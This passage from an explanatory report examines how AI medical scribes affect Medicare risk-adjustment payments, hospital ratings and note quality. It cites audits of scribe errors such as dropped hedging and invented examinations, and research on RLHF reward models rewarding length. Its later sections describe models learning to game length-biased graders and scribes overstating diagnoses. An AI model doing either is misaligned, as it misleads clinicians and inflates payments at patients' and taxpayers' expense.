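Medicare then corrects the raw score twice. It divides by a normalization factor, which keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1.0, and takes off 5.9 percent because private plans record more diagnoses. For 2027 the factor is 1.079, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), so the payment is:

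monthly payment = base rate × (raw score ÷ 1.079) × 0.941

Suppose the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes is a 72-year-old woman who lives at home, has no Medicaid and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan. For 2027, CMS still uses the coefficients in its *2024 Rate Announcement* (2023), which give a woman of her age a starting score of 0.395. Diabetes adds 0.166. High blood pressure adds nothing because it is not a paid category. A real plan's base rate depends on its bid and the member's county, so this example uses $1,297.74, the average monthly cost that CMS projects for traditional Medicare in 2027.

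1. Without diabetes, the corrected score is 0.344 and the plan gets $447 a month.
2. With diabetes, the corrected score is 0.489 and the plan gets $635 a month.

The difference is $188 a month, or about $2,254 a year. By coincidence, the payment rises by 42 percent, the same percentage as the price of her visit, but the yearly increase in dollars is about 56 times as large.

The same calculation for other diagnoses gives:

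| Added diagnosis | Coefficient | Extra payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | None | $0 |
| Moderate chronic kidney disease | 0.127 | $1,725 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | $2,254 |
| Diabetes, when heart failure is already on record | 0.278 | $3,776 |
| Major depression, moderate or severe | 0.299 | $4,061 |
| Heart failure, not end-stage | 0.360 | $4,889 |

Diabetes raises the risk score more in a patient who also has heart failure, because the formula adds 0.112 for the combination. The formula also adds a bonus based on the number of paid diagnosis categories, starting at the fifth. For a patient who already has nine, a tenth adds $3,857 beyond the payment from its own coefficient.

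One word can change the payment. The formula has no category for mild depression, so "moderate" can be worth $4,061. A coder can't bill a probable diagnosis from an office visit, so if a doctor doesn't notice that an AI draft has dropped her "probably", a suspected condition can be paid as a confirmed one. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026) describes a University of California, Irvine study of 62,811 pairs of note sections, in which clinicians editing AI drafts added hedging more often than they removed it.

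Extra detail doesn't always raise the risk score, though. All three ordinary diabetes categories have the same coefficient, so recording diabetes with complications instead of plain diabetes leaves that part of the score unchanged.

### Why many added entries bring in nothing

Payments for 2027 depend on diagnoses from visits in 2026. A doctor therefore has to record diabetes every year, even though it rarely goes away, and one entry a year is enough. The extra entry in the scribe's note brings the plan $2,254 only if nobody recorded the diabetes at another visit that year. Someone who takes metformin has probably had a visit where a doctor recorded it, so the average gain per added entry must be well below the figures in the table.

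This makes the published figures on scribes and diagnoses hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues cite two and mention no comparison group for either. Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14 percent more HCC diagnoses per visit with Abridge, according to Abridge's blog. At Texas Oncology, a network of cancer practices, diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe, according to a one-page journal abstract from 2024.

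Even if both figures are right, they don't necessarily mean higher risk scores, because they count diagnoses per visit, while Medicare counts categories per patient per year. If a doctor used to record a man's diabetes at one of his four yearly visits and the scribe now records it at all four, his HCC diagnoses per visit have quadrupled but his risk score is the same. The Texas figure is a weaker guide to risk scores because it includes diagnoses that have no coefficient, such as high blood pressure. A better test would compare how many paid categories are recorded over a full year for patients of doctors with and without a scribe.

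Some scribe makers aim to increase the number of diagnoses recorded each year. DeepScribe's *HCC Code Capture Intelligence for Value-Based Care* advertises better risk scores, an automated list of suspected diagnoses, and a "higher recapture rate of HCC codes", which means recording last year's conditions again. This is evidence of what the company thinks buyers want, but it doesn't include a measured effect.

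Scribes can also lower a score by leaving things out. In a pilot described in HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026), accidental omission was the most common error in 356 reviewed notes. If a scribe's draft omits a patient's heart failure and the doctor doesn't add it, the plan may lose $4,889.

### Who gets the money

The plan keeps the $2,254 unless its contract with the clinic passes on part of it through a fixed payment per patient, shared savings or a bonus that depends on risk scores. If the contract gave the clinic 80 percent of what Medicare pays for each member, one sentence about diabetes would bring the clinic about $1,800. Such a clinic would have a much stronger reason to buy a scribe for the added diagnoses than for higher visit levels.

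MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) finds that higher coding intensity lets some plans offer more extra benefits, such as help with vision and hearing, and so attract more members. Taxpayers and everyone who pays Medicare premiums fund these benefits, including people in traditional Medicare, who don't receive them. MedPAC estimates that higher payments to plans add about $175 a year to each person's premium. Most of that is because plans tend to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, not because of coding.

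### Medicare's across-the-board correction

The 5.9 percent reduction is the smallest the law allows. CMS can impose a larger one but never has. MedPAC projects that risk scores in private plans will be about 10 percent higher in 2026 than they would be for similar people in traditional Medicare. After the reduction, they will still be about 4 percent higher, which will cost Medicare $22 billion. The gap before the reduction was about 14 percent in 2024, when Medicare had only begun phasing in its current set of coefficients, which makes scores harder to inflate.

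Insurers reject MedPAC's estimates, and CMS leaders published different coding figures earlier in 2026, according to *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* in Becker's Payer Issues. CMS concluded from its own analysis that a 5.9 percent coding adjustment is enough for 2027.

Whatever the true average, the correction lowers every plan's risk scores by the same 5.9 percent, even though plans code very differently. A plan that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does ends up 5.9 percent short, while one that codes 20 percent higher keeps an advantage of about 13 percent (1.20 × 0.941 = 1.129). In 2024, eight insurers averaged more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare, while 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the reduction. Several organizations asked CMS to make larger cuts for the plans that code most heavily and smaller cuts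 for those that code least, but CMS kept the uniform rate.

Normalization could also cancel some of the gains from scribes. Doctors in traditional Medicare are buying the same tools. If fuller notes raised the average score there by 3 percent, CMS would eventually raise the normalization factor by about 3 percent, which would lower every private plan's scores. Plans whose doctors also used scribes would roughly break even, and the rest would lose money, much like the practices without scribes in the fixed-budget example.

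Average risk scores in traditional Medicare rose by 2 percent from 2024 to 2025, compared with about 1 percent a year before the pandemic. Scribes may have contributed, but so might patients returning to care after the pandemic, and CMS doesn't separate the causes. Its policies for 2027 raise payments to private plans by 2.48 percent, or by 4.98 percent including the continued growth it expects in their risk scores from changes in population and coding (CMS, 2026).

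CMS calculated the coefficients from diagnoses and costs in 2018 and 2019, before AI scribes were common, so the 0.166 for diabetes reflects patients whose doctors made the effort to record it. If scribes now add milder cases, those patients will probably cost less than the formula predicts, even when every diagnosis is correct. Newer data would reduce that error. For 2027, CMS proposed a model based on more recent years but then decided to keep the old one.

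### Audits, and diagnoses with no visit behind them

Medicare uses risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits to address individual false diagnoses, which the uniform reduction does not correct. Reviewers check whether the medical record supports the diagnoses a plan submitted. Unsupported diagnoses can also expose a plan to penalties under the False Claims Act.

Results varied widely by condition in a separate federal audit program for plans sold to individuals and small businesses. CMS's *2024 Benefit Year HHS Risk Adjustment Data Validation (HHS-RADV) Results* reports that reviewers confirmed 87 percent of heart failure diagnoses, but only 46 percent in a category that includes colorectal, kidney and some breast cancers. Perhaps some of the unconfirmed diagnoses were for cancers the patient no longer had. The inspector general's results for the Alabama plan were far worse, but those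 auditors picked cases at high risk of error.

A scribe will probably help a plan pass such audits whether the doctor assessed the diabetes or only said "good" out of habit, because the auditor sees only the note.

Plans also find diagnoses by searching patients' charts after visits. They submit these diagnoses to Medicare in "chart review records", some of which are not linked to any visit. Plans submitted 88.8 million of these unlinked records in 2023 for payment in 2024. CMS could not match about 85 percent of them by patient, provider and date to the visits and services that plans had reported.

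CMS will stop counting unlinked diagnoses for 2027 payments, except for members who have just switched from another company's Medicare Advantage plan. The change starts with the July 2027 payments, when CMS will also adjust its January to June payments, according to CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026). The new limits on sources of diagnoses, as first proposed without the exception for switchers, would have reduced average payments by 1.53 percent, according to JD Supra's *CMS CY 2027 Advance Notice Includes Flat Rate Increase And Modified Methodologies*.

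This is a sensible rule, but it may make scribes more valuable to plans. A diagnosis in a scribe's note is already linked to a visit, so plans that lose diagnoses from chart reviews have more reason to want them in visit notes. Some organizations that commented on the rule wanted CMS to also exclude diagnoses from health risk assessments that led to no treatment, but CMS didn't. A diagnosis from a face-to-face visit still counts, even if the clinician only said "good, keep taking the metformin."

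### How a hospital's death rate can improve on paper

Recorded diagnoses affect hospital ratings through a similar formula. A rating organization uses age, recorded diagnoses and other facts to estimate each patient's chance of dying, then adds up those chances to get the hospital's expected number of deaths. The observed-to-expected ratio is actual deaths divided by expected deaths, and lower is better.

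If a hospital has 1,000 patients, each with a 2 percent predicted risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 20. If 20 patients die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.0. Suppose fuller records then add diagnoses that raise the predicted risk for half the patients to 3 percent. The expected number of deaths becomes 500 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.03, or 25, and the ratio falls to 0.8 even though 20 patients still die.

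The lower ratio may be the right one. If those 500 patients really were that ill, the old records made the hospital look worse than it was. Hospitals employed people to fix such records long before AI scribes existed. *How AI Documentation Tools Are Making Upcoding Worse* (Dashevsky, 2026), a physician's opinion piece, describes teams that read through patients' charts for conditions the doctors never formally listed, such as mildly low sodium. Dashevsky says poor documentation skews quality reporting but gives no figures for the size of the effect.

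The insurers' data on hospital coding allow a rough guess at how far documentation alone could lower the ratio. In the tenth of hospitals where coding grew fastest, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. If a rating formula gave patients in complex stays three times the predicted risk of other patients, expected deaths at those hospitals would have risen by about 13 percent. With no change in actual deaths, a ratio of 1.0 would have fallen to 0.88 at those hospitals and to 0.96 at the rest. So the drop to 0.8 in the example above is probably larger than most hospitals could achieve by documentation alone.

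That guess depends on an invented risk, and the insurers' data don't separate scribes from other causes of coding growth. The large scribe studies, including the Wisconsin trial and the UCSF study, examined clinicians' time, well-being, notes and billing, so any effect of scribes on death ratios is still inferred from how the formula works.

The gain would also shrink if every hospital did the same. Suppose fuller records raise expected deaths by a quarter at nearly every hospital, and the rating organization then refits its formula so that expected deaths again match actual deaths nationally. The hospitals with fuller records return to a ratio of 1.0. A hospital that kept its old records, with 20 deaths and 20 expected, now has only 16 expected. Its ratio rises to 1.25, though its patients fared no worse.

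### Measures that a sentence can satisfy

Other quality measures depend on whether the record shows that something was done. If a measure counts advice to stop smoking, a doctor who gives the advice but forgets to write it down gets no credit. A scribe fixes that, but it may also earn the doctor full credit for saying "you really should quit" on the way out, because the measure counts that the same as a ten-minute conversation.

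Measures like these affect payments. Medicare Advantage plans get star ratings for quality, and MedPAC expects the bonuses for high ratings to cost about $16 billion in 2026. It also thinks patients can learn little about the quality of care from the ratings.

How easily a scribe can improve a score depends on how the measure defines success. *Depression Screening and Follow-Up*, which CMS planned to publish from 2026 without counting it toward star ratings, requires a standardized questionnaire and follow-up care for patients who screen positive. Asking a patient how she has been feeling doesn't qualify, however well the scribe documents it. A draft that recorded that question as "screened for depression, negative" would be false, and the error might be hard to spot in a note that otherwise looked fine.

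### When a fuller record makes a rating worse

Better recording can also reveal failures. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients and records depression screening for 40 of them. Eight screen positive, and all eight get follow-up care. With a scribe, the clinic also records 40 screenings that it used to do without writing down. Eight of those patients screened positive, but only two got follow-up. The recorded screening rate doubles to 80 percent, while the follow-up rate falls from 100 to 62.5 percent. The lower follow-up rate is more accurate, and the record now includes six patients who need help.

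Deaths are counted whether or not the notes mention them, but a mild complication may appear in the data only if someone writes it down. If a hospital has 10 recorded complications and 10 expected, and fuller notes bring the recorded number to 15, its ratio of recorded to expected complications rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Even if the notes also raise the expected number to 12.5, the ratio is still 1.2. Much depends on when the condition began. An illness the patient arrived with can raise the expected number, while one that developed in the hospital may count as a complication. A scribe that records the timing vaguely could therefore make the rating better or worse.

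A diagnosis can also determine which patients a measure covers. CMS tracks how many older plan members with dementia take an antipsychotic drug without an appropriate reason. Recording dementia for a forgetful patient who takes an antipsychotic can bring him into the measure, where his prescription counts against the plan. But under the definition CMS described in 2023, the prescription counts as appropriate if even one claim during the year lists bipolar disorder or schizophrenia in any diagnosis field. If his daughter mentions an old bipolar diagnosis and the scribe puts it in the assessment, the plan's rate improves even though his treatment hasn't changed.

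## What AI scribes add, leave out and get wrong

Hospitals that defend scribes and insurers that complain about them both tend to assume that the software writes fuller notes. A fuller note can have more text, more statements or more diagnoses, and one can increase without the others. For example, a note can describe one diagnosis in three paragraphs, or add a second in four words. An extra diagnosis affects a bill or a risk score far more than extra paragraphs do, but researchers have measured the number of diagnoses least.

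### Length

Two before-and-after studies found slightly longer notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice*, followed physicians at the University of California, Irvine, who had started using one of two scribes. After three months, the 31 with complete data wrote 9,253 characters per appointment, up 12 percent from 8,295, and their average progress note grew by about 7 percent. The 7 percent rise is statistically significant according to the paper's text, but its table doesn't mark it as significant at three months. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* reports that the progress notes of 92 clinicians grew by about 5 percent, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters.

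Emergency doctors at Stanford wrote shorter notes with a scribe. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, compared 1,881 visits documented with a scribe to 8,463 without one. They adjusted for the physician, the care area, the number of diagnoses, and the patient's age and acuity. The scribe notes were 690 characters shorter, about 6 percent of the average note without one. But physicians decided at each visit whether to use the scribe, and they used it more for younger, less sick patients and far more for video visits. If they also chose it for cases they expected to be simple, the adjustment can't account for that.

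Local templates and habits probably affect note length more than the scribe does. Typical Stanford notes had more than 8,000 characters (well over 1,000 words) with or without a scribe. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports a median of 203 words for signed notes in another emergency department. Guo and colleagues also suspect that templates built into the scribes added some of the extra text they measured.

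### Number of statements

In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split notes into single factual statements. They counted an average of 36.9 statements in each AI-generated note, compared with 19.1 in each clinician's note.

This result doesn't show that commercial scribes double the content of a medical record. The clinicians were therapists treating rehabilitation inpatients at a single site, and their notes were very short, with a median of 140 words. The researchers generated the AI notes by prompting general language models such as GPT-5 Pro, and no clinician edited the output.

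The average of 36.9 may also be too high for an ordinary draft. The study was testing a second step that looks for facts missing from a draft and adds them, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the average includes these longer versions. The second step added about 22 to 50 statements per note, depending on the model. If the average includes the longer versions, the first drafts may have been much closer in size to the therapists' notes.

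### Number of diagnoses

At Stanford, the median visit had one diagnosis with or without a scribe. This is a weak test of whether scribes add diagnoses, because many emergency visits concern a single complaint and the patients seen with a scribe were less sick. Figures from Riverside Health and Texas Oncology suggest more diagnoses per visit, but neither set included a comparison group.

Clinicians' descriptions suggest how a scribe could add diagnoses. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine who used Abridge. A few said that drafts turned a keyword into a separate diagnosis, split one condition into several, or moved an old diagnosis mentioned in passing into the assessment and plan. Interviews can't show how often this happens or how often the extra entry stays in the final note.

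AI scribes make clinic notes a little longer and may make emergency notes shorter. Nobody has shown with a good comparison that the scribes increase the number of diagnoses.

### An audit of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and checked the 565 resulting notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British primary care doctors with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with details that scribes tend to mishandle. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI.

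The audit had three steps:

1. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error and the last looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 suspected errors.
2. The same model set aside those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every suspected error. A third model settled disagreements. In the end, 618 errors survived.

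At least one of the 618 findings appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). Several passes could catch the same mistake, so by one count the findings represent only about 265 distinct errors. The share of notes with an error ranged from 21 percent for Scribe A to 42 percent for Scribe C. Scribe A received written transcripts while the other two worked from audio, so these rates aren't a fair ranking.

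The largest group, 111 findings, concerned medications and allergies. One note listed half the paracetamol dose the clinician had given. Another recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. In 93 findings, the scribe had invented the patient's name or sex, and one note named a patient "Gemzar", after a chemotherapy drug. A scribe in a real clinic would often get the name and date from the patient's record, which these products didn't have. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 percent.

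Scribes B and C also wrote up physical examinations for ten telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C's note still described the rash in the physical examination section.

In another visit, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, but immediately changed to a wrist brace. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B also recorded the splint as delivered. All 11 of the audit's findings of this kind come from that one visit and amount to about two distinct errors. Nobody knows how often scribes make this mistake.

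Clinicians checked small samples of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers also slipped in 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians called all of those real too. Either the AI reviewers were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

The audit also has no human-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found invented content in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits.

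### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

Fox and colleagues then compared the results under different reviewers and instructions for a fifth of the notes, which had 1,295 suspected errors. Under the strict instruction, used in the main audit, the reviewer was to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. Under the lenient one, the reviewer was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable.

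| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows use the same model, notes and transcripts, so most of the gap must come from the instruction. The two results are consistent, because the lenient reviewer kept every error the strict panel had confirmed and added 889 more. About three in ten notes had an error that was hard to defend, and nearly all had something a careful reader might change. A vendor could honestly advertise either figure, so an error rate means little unless the vendor also publishes the instructions used to produce it.

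The instructions given to reviewers matter most for text under the wrong heading. The strict panel confirmed 4.3 percent of these suspected errors, while the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5 percent. A strict reviewer can treat the placement as a matter of preference, but moving a diagnosis from the list of past conditions to the plan can raise the bill.

### Why long notes still leave things out

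*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Taylor, Jost and colleagues, describes a 356-note pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians checked their own AI drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions, the most common error, in 18 percent of the drafts, invented content in 11.5 percent, and accidental inclusions, such as a remark attributed to the wrong person, in 9.3 percent. They rated the errors in 5.3 percent of drafts as a serious risk to the patient if nobody corrected them.

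Fox and colleagues found omissions in a similar share of notes, 15.4 percent. But omissions made up only 23 percent of their confirmed errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits. Their strict standard explains much of the gap, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact wasn't needed. The panel confirmed only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6 percent of suspected inventions. The researchers rechecked 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had dismissed ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

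A long note can still be incomplete because an AI scribe works only from the conversation. Rehabilitation therapists watch how a patient walks and how much help she needs to stand, and may never say any of it aloud. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the transcript didn't support about 55 percent of the statements in the therapists' notes, so a scribe working only from audio couldn't have supplied those statements reliably.

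The models also left out things that the transcript supported. The best of three models tested on this captured only 64 percent of such statements from the therapists' notes. About three-quarters of the statements in the models' first drafts had no match in the therapist's note. Drafts left out less in simulated general-medicine visits, where comparable ones captured 77 to 83 percent of the expert's statements.

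Clinicians in the Irvine interviews said they cut wordy paragraphs and repeated plans, then added denials of symptoms that the drafts had missed, which can help rule out a disease. At UC Davis, one draft noted a patient's ability to use a computer, while another left out the patient's discussion of weight loss and fatigue.

Reviewers disagree on whether AI notes are more thorough overall. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters compared 18 pairs of notes and gave the AI versions 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, against 3.94 for the clinicians'. The AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). But in a larger comparison cited by Fox and colleagues, with 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, the AI notes scored lower on every quality measured.

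### When "possible" disappears

Because outpatient coding rules exclude uncertain diagnoses, a coder who reads "swollen ankles, possible heart failure" can record only the swelling. If the scribe's draft says "heart failure" and the doctor signs it, the coder records heart failure, which can be worth $4,889 a year to a Medicare Advantage plan. For hospital stays, however, a coder can generally treat a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as if it were confirmed.

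Losing the word "possible" mainly affects the risk score and may not change the visit level. A new problem with an uncertain outlook counts as moderate complexity, so "possible heart failure" can support a 99214 just as well as confirmed heart failure can.

Some clinicians at Irvine told Guo and colleagues that their scribe drops words that express uncertainty. One said that when they say "possibly", the AI "writes it as if it's definitive". Another said that unless they say aloud that a test is meant to confirm a diagnosis, the diagnosis appears in the draft as confirmed.

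*Examine Clinicians’ Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Irvine comparison of 62,811 AI-drafted note sections with the signed versions. In the text they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. The most common swap, made 71 times, was from "likely" to "possibly". Overall, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain.

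This suggests that drafts are somewhat overconfident on balance, but it is weak evidence about diagnoses in particular. The researchers' list of hedging words includes "or" and "if", so many of the changes probably had nothing to do with a diagnosis. They also didn't compare the edits with transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether a doctor who added "possibly" was restoring what she said in the visit or had second thoughts.

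The important cases for billing are those where the scribe drops a "possible" and the doctor doesn't notice. This study can't measure how often this happens. The 2,516 changes toward certainty also matter, because such an edit can turn a diagnosis that coders must ignore into one they can use.

### What clinicians change before signing

Most clinicians edit the AI drafts, but the amount varies widely. Among 960 notes from the UC Davis pilot, the median share of words changed was 9 percent, and physicians left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. One physician changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words, and another changed 69.3 percent. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identifies a group of heavy editors, 13.5 percent of the total, who probably restructured whole drafts.

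If clinicians mostly add text, the scribe's unnecessary text will stay in the note. In the emergency department with the 203-word notes, the median edit added 50 words and deleted none. At Irvine, though, signed notes were modestly shorter than the drafts, according to earlier work that Guo and colleagues summarize in their interview study. Clinicians there most heavily edited the assessment and plan, which matters most for billing.

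Clinicians also tend to edit the kinds of facts that affect a bill. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40 percent of the edits, medications in 27 percent and diagnoses in 26 percent. Only 4 percent changed how certain a statement sounded. The sample included only edited notes, so these figures can't show how many drafts go through unchanged.

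None of these studies measured how many errors clinicians catch. A doctor can rewrite half a note and still miss a false diagnosis, or correct one by deleting a single word. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2 percent of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have had a looser standard for what counts as an error.

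Clinicians' edits can also push scores up. One clinician in the Irvine interviews said that more detail in the note allows more "coding and billing" to justify the visit level. Another recorded how ill patients were so that the expected mortality would be "appropriate" when compared with actual deaths. Both clinicians' edits may have been accurate, but such edits can make the signed note more favorable to the hospital than the scribe's draft.

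### Which errors can raise a score

The table applies the payment rules to the errors above. It assumes that the doctor signs the note without fixing them.

| Error in the note | Visit level | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible" missing from a diagnosis | Usually no change | Can rise |
| An old diagnosis, or a relative's, in the plan | Can rise | Can rise |
| One condition split into two | Can rise | Usually no change |
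| A planned test recorded as done | Usually no change | No change |
| An examination that never took place | No change since 2021 | No change |
| The doctor's working diagnosis left out | Can fall | Can fall |
| A wrong dose or a missing allergy | Usually no change | No change |
| Invented dates, repetition, trivial detail | No change | No change |

Only the errors in the last row are mostly clutter, and even an invented date can mislead the next doctor. A wrong dose or a missing allergy brings in no money but could seriously harm the patient. Some errors could also add a separate charge, since clinics can sometimes bill for fitting a splint and "Thumb spica applied" might put a treatment on the bill that the patient never received.

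The Fox audit gives little sign that scribes' errors mainly raise revenue. It sorted most of its findings into 17 groups, and none consists of added diagnoses. One of the largest groups contains 53 findings in which Scribe A left out working diagnoses, which would tend to lower a bill.

But the audit was poorly suited to finding errors that raise scores. One pass looked for plans that the scribe had recorded as done and possibilities it had recorded as definite, which would include a missing "possible". The strict panel confirmed only 4.5 percent of these suspected errors, the lowest rate for any category.

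The diabetes entry in the longer of the two example notes would probably pass such an audit too, because the transcript supports everything in it except perhaps the plan to review the diabetes at the next visit. UC Davis's category of accidental inclusions is the closest to a count of such entries, but its 9.3 percent also covers misattributed remarks and trivia such as computer skills.

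## Whether anyone asked for the thoroughness

The doctor who saw the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes never asked for a second entry in the plan, but the note included one. Language models may tend to write full notes because of how their developers trained them. Scribe companies may have designed their products to produce such notes, for example with a template that has a heading for every problem. And some hospitals want notes that bring in more money. All three causes can affect the same product, but it matters which has the largest effect, because different people would have to fix each one.

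### How training rewards longer answers

Many developers turn a language model into a useful assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to score any answer, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. If people even slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model can learn to give answers higher scores just for being longer.

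Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward from reinforcement learning from human feedback came from longer answers. On one set of general questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 percent of the gain remained. The share was 27 percent for a set of conversations and 53 percent for technical questions, where the answers had little room to get longer.

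They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On the general questions, automated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. But the answers trained for length averaged only 118 tokens, so length alone can't explain the preference. The training seems to have made the answers more descriptive too.

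Some of the preference for length may be reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and sometimes ask for detail. A doctor reading about an unfamiliar patient might well do the same.

### Where length bias stands now

The bias toward longer answers still looked general in 2024, when *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* reported that ten commonly used reward models all scored GPT-4's detailed answers higher than its concise ones.

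Newer reward models don't consistently favor length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school math problems with a wrong answer and a correct one, and wrote the correct one both concisely (171 words on average) and at length (477 words). An older model favored the long version. Several newer ones penalized it, sometimes so heavily that they chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

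Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, and the best recent judges no longer seem to favor padding. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between two answers (below 0.011 for every judge). Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better of two answers to math and science questions. All five judges released in 2026 turned against the padded answer more often than chance would explain, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including Llama, favored answers with added filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

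Models still write more than they need to. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, such as "Who wrote 1984?" GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to the minimum, with a typical excess of 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). The models received no standing instructions, so the test shows how much they write when nobody has asked for brevity, but a scribe company can ask for it.

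Most of these experiments test padding, meaning more words for the same content. The diabetes entry is a different kind of excess because it is short and adds a fact, so a judge that penalizes padding may still reward the entry. In *Judging the Judges*, every model usually preferred the longer answer, correctly, when the shorter one had lost real content. So recent progress against length bias is probably less effective at keeping extra diagnoses out of a note than extra adjectives. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from general questions rather than clinical notes.

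### Why note evaluations favor more content

The way a company grades its scribe's notes can also make them longer. Suppose a grader takes off one point when a note lacks a fact the grader wanted, and a tenth of a point when it includes one the grader didn't want. A scribe trained on those scores gains, on average, by including any fact with more than a 9 percent chance of being wanted (0.1 ÷ 1.1). If both mistakes lose one point, the threshold is 50 percent. If true but unnecessary facts lose nothing, the scribe scores best by including every true fact.

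There are good reasons to worry more about omissions than additions. A missing allergy can kill a patient, while an unnecessary sentence usually just wastes time. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences in which omissions were more than twice as common as inventions (3.45 against 1.47 percent). They also justify their focus on omissions partly by the effect on reimbursement. That is reasonable, but an evaluation that counts lost payment as a harm of omissions should also count unearned payment as a harm of additions.

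In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a version containing one error. In most pairs, the error is a missing fact that was established in the transcript. They acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave out some of these facts, so their standard is stricter than good clinical writing requires.

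However, their results complicate the idea that automated grading favors long notes. AI judges were fairly good at ranking the clean note above one with false or altered content, scoring 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. On omissions they scored only 0.50 to 0.63, so a company that relies on an ordinary AI judge is not pushing its scribe very hard toward completeness. But the judges were looking for errors, and they would find none in a true but unnecessary entry about diabetes.

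Some evaluations do measure excess. *FactsR* (2025) scores notes for conciseness, completeness and whether the transcript supports them. In its test, filtering out irrelevant facts before writing the note raised conciseness from 0.851 to 0.946 without reducing completeness, which rose slightly from 0.802 to 0.821.

### Google's longer notes

A study from Google shows that graders can like a long note even when the people who use it find it annoying. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a system that drafts a note for a supervising doctor but, unlike a scribe, also interviews the patient by text and proposes the diagnosis. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario also went to a primary care doctor and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who did the same job under the same rules.

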